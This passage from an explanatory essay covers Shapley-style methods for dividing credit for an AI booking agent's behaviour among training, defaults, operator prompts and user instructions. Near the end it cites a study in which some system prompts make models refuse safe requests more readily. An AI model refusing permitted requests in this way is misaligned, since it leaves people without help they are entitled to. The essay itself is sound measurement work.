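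Log-odds are also infinite at 0 and 100 percent. If the agent never books a partner hotel in some cell, the analyst has to replace the zero with a small number. The step up to 10 percent is then worth 2.4 if the analyst enters 1 percent and 4.7 if the analyst enters 0.1 percent, and nothing in the data supports choosing one over the other.

### Log-probability of an output

An analyst who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the log-probability of a fixed piece of text under each coalition by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each cell needs only one calculation because the analyst doesn't have to sample the agent's output repeatedly.

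*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) uses this outcome to study anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull an estimate towards it. Each prompt mentions a number, asks whether some percentage, such as the share of Asian countries in the United Nations, is higher or lower, and then asks for an estimate. The prompt has four fields: the scene, the comparison, the question and the anchor number. The paper measures all 16 combinations of these fields, replacing absent ones with empty text, and computes exact Banzhaf values for the log-probability of each answer from 0% to 100%. The six models are small and open, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. The arithmetic is the same for four layers as for these four parts of one prompt.

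A higher anchor generally raised the expected answer. The anchor field's Banzhaf value did not always rise too, and for GPT-Neo-125M it often fell as the estimates rose. This is largely because the two measures concern different outcomes. The study averages the Banzhaf values over all 101 possible answers. If an anchor made every answer twice as likely, that average would rise but the expected answer would not change. An analyst who wants to know what raised the estimate should divide credit for the expected answer.

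Another weakness of log-probability for agents is that it measures the probability of one exact wording. The hotel agent could make the same booking with a differently phrased message, so a system prompt that demands formal English would get credit for the booking when it only affected the phrasing. Scoring only the hotel's name in the booking command avoids this, but it doesn't work if the agent's earlier reasoning stays fixed in the context. Once the agent has written "the partner hotel looks best", the name follows almost regardless of which layers remain. Many commercial models also don't expose log-probabilities.

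### Similarity to the actual response

When only text is available, the analyst can compare each new response with the original one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for any function that turns output text into a number. Its scalarizers include the similarity of two texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and a second model's estimate of whether one text implies the other. In tests on summaries and question answering, some of these text-only scores gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities.

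Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, used Shapley values to divide credit for an agent's response among its tools. The value of a set of tools is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two responses, one produced with only those tools and one with all of them. Horovicz tested GPT-4o-mini with up to eight tools, such as a calculator and a stock-price lookup, and estimated the Shapley values from a sample of tool sets. For "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98 across three runs. Across the test prompts, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool.

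That last test is weaker than it looks because it uses the same similarity measure as the scores it checks. AgentSHAP shows which tools the response depended on, using that response as the standard even if it is wrong. Similarity also combines all differences in meaning into one number. "I've booked you a room at the partner hotel" and the same sentence with an independent hotel's name would probably have similar embeddings, even though the dispute is about which hotel the agent booked. The measure suits open-ended answers with no single feature to count, but an action that leaves a record, such as a payment, is better counted directly.

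### Graded harms and benefits

Some outcomes are amounts. A user might care how much extra the partner hotel cost, and averaging that extra cost in euros across runs would distinguish a 5-euro difference from a 200-euro one. One very expensive run can dominate the average, so the analyst should also show the spread.

When an outcome has no natural numerical measure, analysts often use a language model to grade it. *MemLens* (2026), a system for managing an agent's stored memories, computes Shapley values from a judge model's ratings of how useful each set of memories was for the task. Any bias in the grades then becomes part of the outcome being divided. If the judge gives longer answers higher grades, a layer that makes the agent wordy will get credit for usefulness.

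Combining several grades into one outcome is fairly easy because Shapley values are additive. An analyst can publish a separate set of values for each grade and let readers choose the weights. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, discuss an outcome that weighs a model's helpfulness against its harmlessness.

### Scoring a long task

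An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and the analyst has to choose whether to score the final result, one decisive step or the whole sequence.

People usually care about the final result, and it counts whichever route the agent takes. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) measures the final accuracy of an agent with all 32 combinations of five components, including tools, memory and planning. Memory's Shapley value was slightly negative on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and slightly positive on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An effect that small could easily change sign through noise, but the value of reflection, in which the agent reviews its own work, also rose from 0.004 on HotpotQA to 0.065 on GSM8K. "Task success" is therefore an incomplete outcome unless the analyst names the tasks. A final score also doesn't show how the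 agent reached the result. An agent that asked before paying gets the same score as one that didn't if they book the same room.

A single step is the better choice when the complaint concerns one act. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, contrast this with the more common search for the step at which a failed task went wrong. In one of their examples, a customer asks about a late parcel and the agent issues a refund. Nothing failed, but the business would still want to know why, and the cause turns out to be a stored memory of refunds that earned high ratings. Their method reveals the history of the run piece by piece and records how much each piece raises the log-probability of the final action a:

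gᵢ = log p(a | pieces 1 to i) − log p(a | pieces 1 to i − 1)

Each gᵢ is a marginal contribution measured only in the order in which things happened. If two pieces contain the same information, the earlier one gets all the credit, whereas the Shapley value would average over both orders.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on nine runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a user reports a rainstorm and the agent redirects a delivery from the front door to the garage. The highest score went to the agent's own step of updating its memory with the weather, which came after the user's report. That is a fair account of the run, but it doesn't help divide credit among the layers, because the agent's step is itself a product of them. To credit the layers, the analyst has to restart the agent from the beginning for each coalition and let its reasoning change.

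Restarting creates a new difficulty, since some runs never reach the step. In the hotel table, the operator's line alone gives 20 percent partner bookings, and adding training raises that to 50. If the untrained agent completes a booking in only 40 percent of runs and the trained one always does, both choose the partner in half of their completed bookings. Training then adds 30 points when the outcome is measured across all runs, but nothing when it is measured across completed bookings. The first outcome includes training's effect on whether the agent completes a booking, while the second covers only its choice of hotel.

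Scoring an agent's whole sequence of steps by its log-probability is rarely useful. Any exact sequence of dozens of steps is extremely unlikely, and routine steps can affect the score far more than the one that matters. When the process is at issue, scoring a feature of the sequence works better, such as whether the agent ever spent money without confirmation.

### Variance across many outputs

Studies of prompts and models often report percentages that look like shares of credit. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 10 prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each model-prompt pair 100 times, for 12,000 responses. They measured each response's originality, by averaging an automated scorer's ratings of its ideas from 1 to 5, and its fluency, which is the number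 of ideas. They then used a statistical model to split the variance of each measure into four parts.

| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% (the remainder) |
| Repeated runs of the same pair | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The same responses can thus make prompts look almost as important as models or nearly irrelevant, depending on what the researchers measure. The low figure for fluency is unsurprising, since no prompt asked for more ideas. The originality scores are flawed because longer ideas tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.35), although Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place after a correction for length.

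These percentages measure how much each factor contributes to differences among many outputs, which is different from its share of the credit for one action. Suppose that every customer's hotel agent runs with the operator's line in its system prompt. The line then explains none of the variance in bookings, because it never varies, yet deleting it would cut partner bookings from 82 to 30 percent. Haase and colleagues' fluency result is similar. Without any prompt there would be no ideas about bottles to count, but the ten prompts explained only 4 percent of the variance in the number of ideas because their effects on it were similar. A different selection of prompts or models would change the percentages even if every model behaved as before.

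Variance shares also have no sign, so they can't show whether a prompt encouraged or discouraged an action. Haase and colleagues include architecture, training data, default settings and the provider's system prompts in the "model", so its 40.94 percent cannot be read as the share of training.

### Fixing the outcome in advance

Once an analyst has measured all 16 cells, trying another unit or cut-off requires no new measurements. For the hotel agent, the operator's line gets 25 to 50 percent of the credit and the user's clause gets 0 to 25 percent, depending on which of the units and cut-offs above the analyst uses. The developer, which sets both the training and the list order, gets 47 to 50 percent under all of them. An operator who wanted to look less responsible would choose the three-quarters cut-off, and could defend it as a test of whether the agent "reliably" favours the chain.

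Diehl and Wilson show that this kind of manipulation is easy when people use Shapley values to pay for training data. One of their tests concerns the value that must be assigned to sets of data too small to train a sensible model. In a credit dataset, this choice could change the median data point's payment by about five times the average payment. They stress that an honest analyst also faces a problem, because several rules may be equally defensible.

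Tamine and colleagues replaced accuracy with F1, another common score for classifiers, and compared the resulting rankings of data points. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. For Shapley values, the correlation was 0.95 on one of eight datasets but −0.47 on another. Rankings by Banzhaf values changed less than those by Shapley values on seven of the datasets and more on the eighth. Both studies involve far more players than four layers, so the changes may differ in size when credit is divided among the layers.

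The analyst usually knows about the action before starting, because somebody has complained about it. The analyst can still write down the event, the unit, the step to score and the treatment of unfinished runs before anyone runs the coalitions. In a dispute, the developer and the operator should both agree to that statement, because an outcome fixed in advance can still be slanted. Publishing the results for all 16 coalitions lets others convert them to another unit, but not recover an event that nobody recorded. The logs should therefore keep more than the chosen outcome needs, including whether the agent asked before it paid.

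## Choosing the layers, their owners and their order

The table of 16 values also depends on a particular list of four layers. An analyst who divides the same agent into different layers, or adds the layers in a fixed order, can assign very different credit for the same behaviour.

### What counts as a separate layer

Something can be a separate layer only if it can be changed without changing the others. The table needs a value for every coalition, so each combination of present and absent layers must be an agent that somebody could build and run.

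Product settings usually pass this test. *More Is Not Always Better* could measure every combination of its agent's components because each one could be switched on or off separately. Similarly, the developer can re-sort the hotel agent's list without changing the model or anyone's instructions.

Trained habits are harder to separate into their own layer. Suppose post-training left the model with a habit of taking the first hotel on any list. Users would call that a default too, but the habit sits in the same weights as the ability to follow instructions, and the developer can separate the two only by training again. Adding "don't just take the first hotel" to the system prompt wouldn't isolate the habit, because it also changes the system prompt. Without a second model that never acquired the habit, the habit's effect has to count as part of training.

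| Default | How to change it alone | Where its credit goes |
|---|---|---|
| Preset order of the hotel list | Change a product setting | Defaults |
| Spending limit in the booking tool | Change a product setting | Defaults |
| Text that the developer places ahead of the operator's prompt | Delete the text | Defaults, or a fifth layer |
| Trained habit of taking the first hotel | Train another model without it | Training, unless such a model exists |

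A developer that can train several models can also separate the stages of training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on more positive writing about AI scored better on alignment tests, and that writing still influenced their behaviour after two stages of post-training. Pretraining can therefore have its own effect on a finished model's behaviour, but measuring that effect required comparing models with different training histories.

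A change passes the test if it is technically possible, even if no one would have made it. An operator probably wouldn't bother to write "prefer partner hotels" for a model that ignores instructions, but the analyst can still run that model with that line and needs the result for the table.

The analyst doesn't have to include everything that passes the test. In the hotel example, pretraining is part of the setting. If the analyst made it a fifth layer and assumed that the agent books nothing without it, the outcome would start at 0 instead of 10, leaving 82 points to divide, all of which would depend on pretraining. Pretraining would get 36.3 points, or 44 percent, and the operator's line would fall from 29 points to 18. Adding the electricity supply instead would give the same result. It seems sensible to leave something in the setting if none of the parties thinks it should have been different.

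### Splitting a layer

Developers often post-train models in stages. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes two common stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and preference-based optimisation, in which it learns from judgments about which of several answers is better. An analyst could reasonably count these as two layers instead of one.

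Suppose both stages are needed for every effect that training has. The 30 points that training shared with the operator's line are now split among three layers, 10 each. The 12 points that also depended on the user's clause are split among four, 3 each. Each stage gets 13 points, so training's total rises from 19 to 26, or from 26.4 to 36.1 percent. The operator's falls from 29 to 23, even though the agent hasn't changed.

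The effect of a split depends on how the parts work together:

| How the analyst counts | Training | List order | Operator's line | User's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 19 | 15 | 29 | 9 |
| Training as two stages, both needed | 26 | 15 | 23 | 8 |
| Training as two stages, either one enough | 12 | 15 | 35 | 10 |
| Operator's line as two phrases, both needed | 13 | 15 | 36 | 8 |

When either training stage is enough on its own, training loses credit because neither stage is necessary, while the operator's line still is. If each stage independently supplied half of training's effect, the total would stay at 19.

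The last row matters most in a dispute. Neither "prefer" nor "partner hotels" has any effect without the other, so an analyst could present them as two layers. If the bookings caused a scandal, the developer would want to split the operator's sentence, the operator would want to split the developer's training, and each could defend its split as more precise.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study the same problem among people who sell training data and can register under several names. Their formula covers a term that needs n players, one of whom splits into k parts that are all needed. The split multiplies that player's total from the term by

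nk / (n + k − 1)

For training's term with the operator's line, n and k are both 2, so training's 15 points become 15 × 4/3 = 20. For the three-way term, its 4 points become 4 × 6/4 = 6. These add up to the 26 in the table. As the number of stages grows, the total approaches 42, training's leave-one-out effect. Burnat and Davidson also prove that no payment rule can both match the Shapley values for every list of players and prevent people from gaining by splitting.

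Switching to another rule helps less than it first appears. When training is split into two necessary stages, their Banzhaf values still total 18, in line with Burnat and Davidson's result for a two-way split. But the Banzhaf value of the operator's line drops from 28 to 19, and the sum of all the values drops from 69 to 58.5, so training's share of the sum rises from 26.1 to 30.8 percent. Leave-one-out does worse, because it gives each stage the full 42 points.

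The more often an agent's parts depend on one another, the more often this matters. *More Is Not Always Better* reports 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Some of those cases may be noise, but joint effects of this kind make splitting advantageous.

### The Owen value

One remedy is to agree on groups before dividing anything. The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, divides the total among groups and then divides each group's share among its members. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) describes this as two levels of bargaining, one between groups and one within each group. In the game between groups, called the quotient game, each group is either wholly present or wholly absent.

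For a layer i in a group of g layers, with m groups in all:

Owen(i) = Σ over H and A of [ |H|! · (m − |H| − 1)! / m! ] · [ |A|! · (g − |A| − 1)! / g! ] · [ v(H and A with i) − v(H and A) ]

H is any set of other groups, with all their layers present, and A is any set of other layers from i's own group. Both fractions are ordinary Shapley weights, one for the order of the groups and one for the order of the layers within i's group. The formula therefore averages only over orders in which each group's layers are added consecutively. If training is split into two stages, there are five layers and 120 possible orders, and the two stages are adjacent in 48 of them.

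If the two stages form one group and every other layer is in a group by itself, the first stage to arrive adds nothing, since both are needed. The second adds everything that training as a whole would have added at that point. Each stage therefore gets half of 19, or 9.5 points, and the operator's line is back at 29. The group's total doesn't depend on the number of stages or how they interact, because the quotient game contains only the original 16 cells. Calculating each stage's share does require the cells with only one stage present. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) calls a version with Banzhaf weights the Banzhaf-Owen value.

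The difficulty is then how to choose the groups. In data markets a seller can hide behind several accounts, so Burnat and Davidson group pieces of data by evidence such as similarity. In tests with duplicates and near-duplicates, this reduced a cheating seller's payment from 1.74 times the honest amount to 0.96 times. Grouping by similarity can't detect a seller who divides a dataset into pieces with nothing in common. Detecting that requires evidence about who owns the accounts. A dispute over an agent should be easier in this respect, since the developer and the operator usually know who wrote what.

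Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, object to treating groups as single players because one group's credit then depends on how everyone else is grouped. They would instead fix the smallest units in advance, compute the ordinary Shapley value of each and add up the values within each group. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies versions of the four standard axioms and keeps a group's total unchanged when others regroup.

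If the analyst fixes two training stages as the smallest units, adding up their credit gives training 26 points, while the Owen value gives it 19. Adding up works well for datasets, where the obvious smallest unit is a single data point. Training and prompts have no obvious smallest unit, since a prompt can be divided into sentences, words or tokens, and a training run into stages, batches or examples. The Owen value, with one group for each of the four layers, therefore looks like the better choice here, provided everyone has agreed on those layers.

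### Totals by owner

People usually argue about parties rather than layers. In the hotel case, the developer set both the training and the list order, so its total is 19 + 15 = 34 points. The operator has 29 and the user has 9. The developer therefore ranks first among the parties, even though the operator's line ranked first among the layers.

Who set the default can matter more than any of the splits above. If the operator had chosen the list order, the totals would be 19 for the developer, 44 for the operator and 9 for the user, even though the agent's behavior and every cell in the table would stay the same. The analyst therefore needs to know who controlled each setting before adding up the totals. A preset that the developer supplied and the operator could have changed but didn't is a difficult case, because the table doesn't show how to assign it. The analyst can keep it on a separate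 line.

An analyst who wants totals by party should split a system prompt that contains text from two parties into one layer per party. Otherwise the operator may get credit for a sentence that the developer inserted.

Adding up the credit for a party's layers can give a different total from treating the party as one player. In *The Shapley Group Value*, Flores, Molina and Tejada (2014) value a group as a unit and ask whether its members gain by acting together. The developer of the hotel agent gets 34 points either way, because no interaction term contains both training and the list order.

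Suppose one company trains the model, sets the list order and writes the system prompt, as happens when a developer sells its own agent directly. If its three layers are counted as separate players, they get 63 points in total and the user gets 9. If the company is counted as a single player, it gets 61 and the user gets 11. The difference comes from the 12 points that need training, the line and the clause, because the user gets a third of them when three players share them and half when two do. Both methods are valid, so a report should specify which one it used.

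### Adding the layers in time order

The ordinary Shapley value averages over all 24 orders of the four layers, including those that put the user's clause before training. An analyst could instead use only the actual chronological order, which was training, then the list order, then the operator's line, then the user's clause.

| Order | Training | List order | Operator's line | User's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
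| As it happened: T, D, S, U | 0 | 10 | 40 | 22 |
| Reversed: U, S, D, T | 42 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 19 | 15 | 29 | 9 |

Any single order assigns all of each positive interaction term to whichever of its layers comes last. The 30 points that require both training and the operator's line go to the operator in time order and to the developer in reverse order. The developer's total is therefore 10 points in time order and 62 in reverse.

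Between these extremes lie asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, introduced to machine learning. They give each order π a weight w(π), with the weights summing to 1:

φ_w(i) = Σ over all orders π of w(π) · [ v(layers before i, with i) − v(layers before i) ]

Weighting all orders equally gives the ordinary Shapley value. Frye and colleagues suggest giving equal weight to every order that respects the known causal relationships and zero to the rest. Their weighting satisfies all four Shapley axioms except symmetry.

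The analyst doesn't need to know the complete order. Assuming only that training comes before the operator's line leaves 12 of the 24 orders. Training then gets 0, the list order 15, the line 48 and the clause 9, so the assumption moves all 19 of training's points to the operator. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package that accepts a partial causal order and treats unordered items as equals.

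Frye and colleagues wanted to give more credit to root causes. In one experiment, a neural network predicted people's incomes from census data. They placed age, sex, race and native country before features those four can influence, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it also helped to predict several of the later features. In another experiment, a model classified one-second recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps. With the steps in time order, the asymmetric values dropped by a factor of about 100 after the first 25, because later steps mostly repeated information from earlier ones.

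Coming first increases a feature's credit in those experiments but reduces training's credit to zero in the hotel case. The features contain overlapping information, and the first one to provide a piece of it gets the credit. Training and the operator's line have an effect only together, so whichever is added second gets all the credit.

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues identified this problem in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023). In one of their examples, the quantity to predict is the product of two independent variables that are equally important and average zero. Knowing only the first variable doesn't help predict the product, so the second gets all the credit. In another, the quantity is the square of the sum of two variables, and the second gets three times as much credit as the first. They conclude that a method meant to find root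 causes can favour the most recent cause. They propose restricting the method to models that add up separate effects of each input, but this excludes an agent whose training determines how it responds to its prompt.

### Should the order of events decide credit?

There is a reasonable case for time order, since it shows how the outcome developed. In the invented table, the trained model with its preset list booked partner hotels in 20 percent of runs, the operator's line raised that to 60 percent, and the user's clause raised it to 82. Apart from the starting point, each figure describes a stage the product actually reached, so the analyst needs only five cells. The later parties could also know what was already in place. The operator, for example, chose its words for a model that follows instructions and could have tested the result before offering it to customers.

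In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) also see some merit in using order when events form a clear temporal chain. They cite psychological work suggesting that people then tend to give most of the credit or blame to the root cause. But for the hotel agent, this is an argument against time order, which gives the earliest layer no credit.

The case against starts with the fact that one layer can come before another without causing it. In the census data, age can influence education, but training the model did not cause the operator to write that line in the system prompt. If it had, say because the developer's setup guide recommended the wording, the analyst would need to account for the causal link. Heskes and colleagues show that an analyst can do this without abandoning symmetry, by letting later causes respond when an earlier one changes and then averaging over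 all orders as usual.

They also show how much an unnecessary assumption about order can distort the credit. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst declares that one input precedes the other, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, even if the supposed causal link between them has zero strength.

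Dates can also change for reasons unrelated to credit. Suppose the operator wrote its line for an older model, and the developer later replaced that model while the line stayed the same. By date, the layers are now list order, operator's line, training and user's clause. This order gives the operator 10 points instead of 40 and training 30 instead of 0. Yet the customer gets the same agent, with the same 82 percent chance of a partner booking. A rule that makes the operator's credit depend on the date of a model update is hard to defend as a way to divide credit for that booking.

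For that purpose, the average over all orders is the safer main figure, and the time-order figures can appear beside it as a history of the product. The average has to leave out some orders when one layer can't exist without another. For example, if a second training stage adjusts the model produced by the first, a coalition with only the second stage has no meaning. Leaving out the orders that put the second stage before the first avoids such coalitions without implying that either stage deserves more credit.

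### Weighted Shapley values

An analyst can also favour some orders without excluding any. Weighted Shapley values do this by giving each layer a positive weight and building the order from the back. The analyst draws the last layer with probability proportional to its weight, then draws the one before it in the same way from those that remain, and so on, so layers with larger weights tend to come later. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this procedure and also combines the weights with strict rules about what must come before what.

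This procedure produces the earlier division in which training had four times the weight of each other layer, because training then comes after the operator's line in four orders out of five. But a larger weight can also reduce a layer's credit. If either training or the line alone were enough to raise bookings by 90 points, whichever came later would add nothing, so the same weight would give training only 18 of the 90. Someone who wants to give training extra credit for its cost or the effort behind it therefore has to check how the layers interact before choosing a weight.

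Lee, Liu and colleagues suggest varying one player's weight while holding the others fixed, to see whose credit is unstable. For the hotel agent, changing the weight of training gives:

| Weight of training | Training | List order | Operator's line | User's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (always first) | 0 | 15 | 46 | 11 |
| 1/4 | 7.3 | 15 | 39.3 | 10.3 |
| 1 (ordinary Shapley) | 19 | 15 | 29 | 9 |
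| 4 | 32 | 15 | 18 | 7 |
| Very large (always last) | 42 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The list order gets 15 points whatever the weights, because it shares no interaction term with training. The operator's line gets between 10 and 46 points, depending on the weights. The line adds 10 points on its own, so the developer and the operator are arguing only about the other 36.

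## Taking away a system prompt or a user instruction

Half the cells in the hotel table come from runs without the operator's line, and half come from runs without the user's clause. These runs need a baseline in place of the missing text, even if it is only a blank, and the choice of baseline affects all of those cells.

### Fixed, random and conditional baselines

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares three general ways to represent absence. In the formulas below, x is the actual setting of every layer, and f gives the outcome for any complete set of settings. For the hotel agent, f would be the percentage of runs that end in a partner booking.

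With a fixed baseline, the analyst chooses one replacement b for each layer and uses it whenever that layer is absent:

v(C) = f(x for the layers in C, b for the rest)

With a random baseline, the analyst draws the replacements from a population, such as the settings of other hotel-booking services, and averages the results:

v(C) = average of f(x for the layers in C, b for the rest), over b drawn from the population

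With a conditional baseline, the analyst finds the cases in the population that share the layers in C and averages their outcomes:

v(C) = average of f(z), over cases z in the population that match x on every layer in C

A random baseline puts the operator's line into settings where it may never have occurred, while a conditional baseline uses only settings where it already occurs. The two can give the line very different amounts of credit.

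Suppose an analyst has records of 100 deployments of the hotel agent. In 50, the list puts partner hotels first and the system prompt includes the line "greet the customer by name". The other 50 have an alphabetical list and no greeting line. The greeting has no effect on bookings, but the agent books a partner hotel in 20 percent of runs with the partner-first list and 10 percent with the alphabetical one. The analyst wants to divide credit in a deployment that has both the greeting and the partner-first list, using an alphabetical list with no greeting as the fixed baseline.

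| Layers present | Fixed | Random | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Greeting only | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Partner-first list only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Shapley value of the greeting** | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| **Shapley value of the list order** | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

The conditional version gives the greeting half the credit because every deployment with the greeting also has the partner-first list. The greeting therefore helps predict bookings, even though deleting it would not change them.

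Sundararajan and Najmi give a more extreme example. A model takes two inputs and returns the square of the second. In nearly all the data, the first input is 1 and the second is 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. In one rare case, both inputs are 5 and the output is 25. Knowing either input identifies the rare case, so the conditional version splits the 22.5-point difference equally and gives 11.25 to an input the model never uses. They saw the same problem in a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes from data on 442 patients. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the other seven also received credit. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such a result that a model relies on an attribute it is supposed to ignore.

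Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to a finished table, and each column above is a valid table with its own unique Shapley values. The greeting is a null player under the fixed and random baselines but not under the conditional one, where its presence raises the value from 15 to 20.

Sundararajan and Najmi obtain a stronger result by applying the axioms to the model instead of the table. They add two conditions: the units of an input must not affect its credit, and an input that can only raise the output must not lose credit when its value rises. For a given baseline, only the fixed-baseline version satisfies all the conditions. But an analyst can't use this result to choose between an empty system prompt and a typical one, because it takes the baseline as given.

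They suggest choosing the baseline with the explanation's user in mind. A rejected loan applicant can't become younger, so the baseline can keep the applicant's actual age and let the credit go to things they could change. Similarly, if the law required every operator to include a privacy notice, the notice could stay in the baseline prompt. Where no single baseline stands out, they suggest a random one.

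Conditional baselines are especially hard to use with prompts because few operators write exactly the same text. If every layer's setting occurs in only one deployment, matching on any layer returns only that deployment, and all the layers get equal credit regardless of their effects. The analyst can count similar prompts as matches, but then has to decide how similar they must be. In the diabetes data, credit changed with the looseness of the match, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose how loose it should be.

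Random baselines have a different weakness: they create combinations nobody would use. A pharmacy's system prompt paired with a request for a hotel in Lyon may produce a refusal that reveals little about the effect of the operator's line. Drawing only from hotel-booking services reduces the problem, as does drawing all the missing layers from the same deployment. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the effect of drawing inputs together with the product of two inputs that are both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. The average product is 0.5 if the analyst draws the inputs together but 0.25 if the analyst draws them separately. When both actual inputs are 1, drawing them separately therefore raises the total to be divided from 0.5 to 0.75.

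If the layers vary independently in the population, the random and conditional versions agree. Operators' choices probably don't vary independently, since a business that earns commission from partner hotels has reason to favour them in several places at once. A fixed or random baseline is therefore safer for dividing credit. A conditional average is still useful for predicting behaviour from logs when nobody can run the agent again.

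### What to put in place of the operator's line

An analyst who uses a fixed baseline has to write or find the actual replacement text. Each option changes what the comparison measures.

| Replacement | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of adding the operator's text |
| Neutral text of equal length | The effect of what the text says, apart from the effect of having extra text there |
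| The developer's standard prompt | The effect of the operator's changes to the standard product |
| A typical operator's prompt | The difference between this operator's choice and common practice |
| The contrary instruction | How far the operator could move the agent by choosing one instruction over its opposite |

When a dispute is about one line of the system prompt, such as "prefer partner hotels", the analyst should delete only that line. The rest of the prompt might explain how to use the booking tool or which currency to charge, and an agent without that information might not complete a booking.

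Comparing the operator's system prompt with the developer's standard prompt makes the operator answerable for omissions as well as additions. If the standard prompt included an instruction to disclose commissions and the operator removed it, the comparison would include the effect of that removal.

Using a typical operator's prompt as the baseline can hide the effect of a common practice. If nearly every hotel-booking service told its agent to prefer partners, replacing this operator's line with a typical one would leave bookings almost unchanged. The operator would get almost no credit even though its line had a large effect. That comparison suits a customer choosing between services, but it would be a poor way for a regulator to judge an industry where everyone did the same thing.

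Using the contrary instruction, "avoid partner hotels", as the baseline has the opposite effect. Even an operator who wrote nothing could get credit for partner bookings, because it could have discouraged them. This makes sense only if the operator had a duty to discourage them. If the law required agents to ignore commissions, for example, a prompt that complied would be a reasonable baseline.

An instruction and its opposite also don't necessarily have equal and opposite effects. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) tested this by varying the text before the sum "3+2=". One slot could hold nothing, a single underscore or one of six instructions, three of which contradicted the other three. Ten more slots could each hold a worked example or nothing, and half the examples were wrong. This gave 8 ×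 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts, which they ran on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

Wrong examples made both models worse at the sum, but correct ones did not always help. The effects of the helpful and contrary instructions varied considerably and were sometimes the opposite of what the text asked for. The same design can be applied to booking a hotel, though that task is very different from a sum. The underscore measures the effect of adding text with almost no content, and the empty slot is a common reference point. Because two instructions can't occupy the same slot, Lauziere and colleagues adjusted the Shapley formula to average each instruction's effect only over prompts that could contain it.

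### Finding neutral text

A replacement that looks neutral can still have a strong effect. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) examines a language model that classifies the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure the effect of "plot", the analyst replaces it with another word. When "brief" has already replaced "confusing", the model gives "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative. Changing "plot" to "practice" raises this to 0.51. "Plot" then appears to push strongly against a negative classification, even though Lu ranks it second among the words that contributed to one. The apparent effect comes mostly from the replacement word, "practice".

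Lu proposes that a replacement should be uninformative, meaning that the probability of the outcome given the replacement alone should equal its general rate:

p(outcome | replacement) = p(outcome)

This is a useful first test of whether a line in a system prompt is neutral, but it isn't sufficient. The user's clause in the hotel table passes because it leaves partner bookings at 10 percent on its own, but it adds 10 points when combined with the partner-first list. An analyst should therefore test a supposedly neutral line in several coalitions. If deleting the line changes the result in any of them, the line isn't neutral for this outcome.

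General encouragement to be helpful is a common choice of neutral text, but it can affect whether the agent acts at all. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts. The prompts stressed eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, and ranged from vague to explicit. One of the vague prompts was "Respond helpfully and directly when you can." For each model and type of prompt, Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated two numbers:

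d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the proportion of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the proportion of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily in general.

Prompts that stressed answering had an average c of 0.553, compared with 0.302 for those that stressed refusal, and every model moved in the same direction. The average d′ varied much less, from 2.46 for answering prompts to 2.25 for prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. More explicit prompts also made models readier to refuse but did not significantly change d′.

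These results affect credit as well as the choice of baseline. An operator might claim that its prompt made an agent safer because the agent refused more unsafe requests. If the agent also refused more safe requests, the prompt may just have made it more reluctant. The analyst needs to test the agent on both kinds of request to tell the difference.

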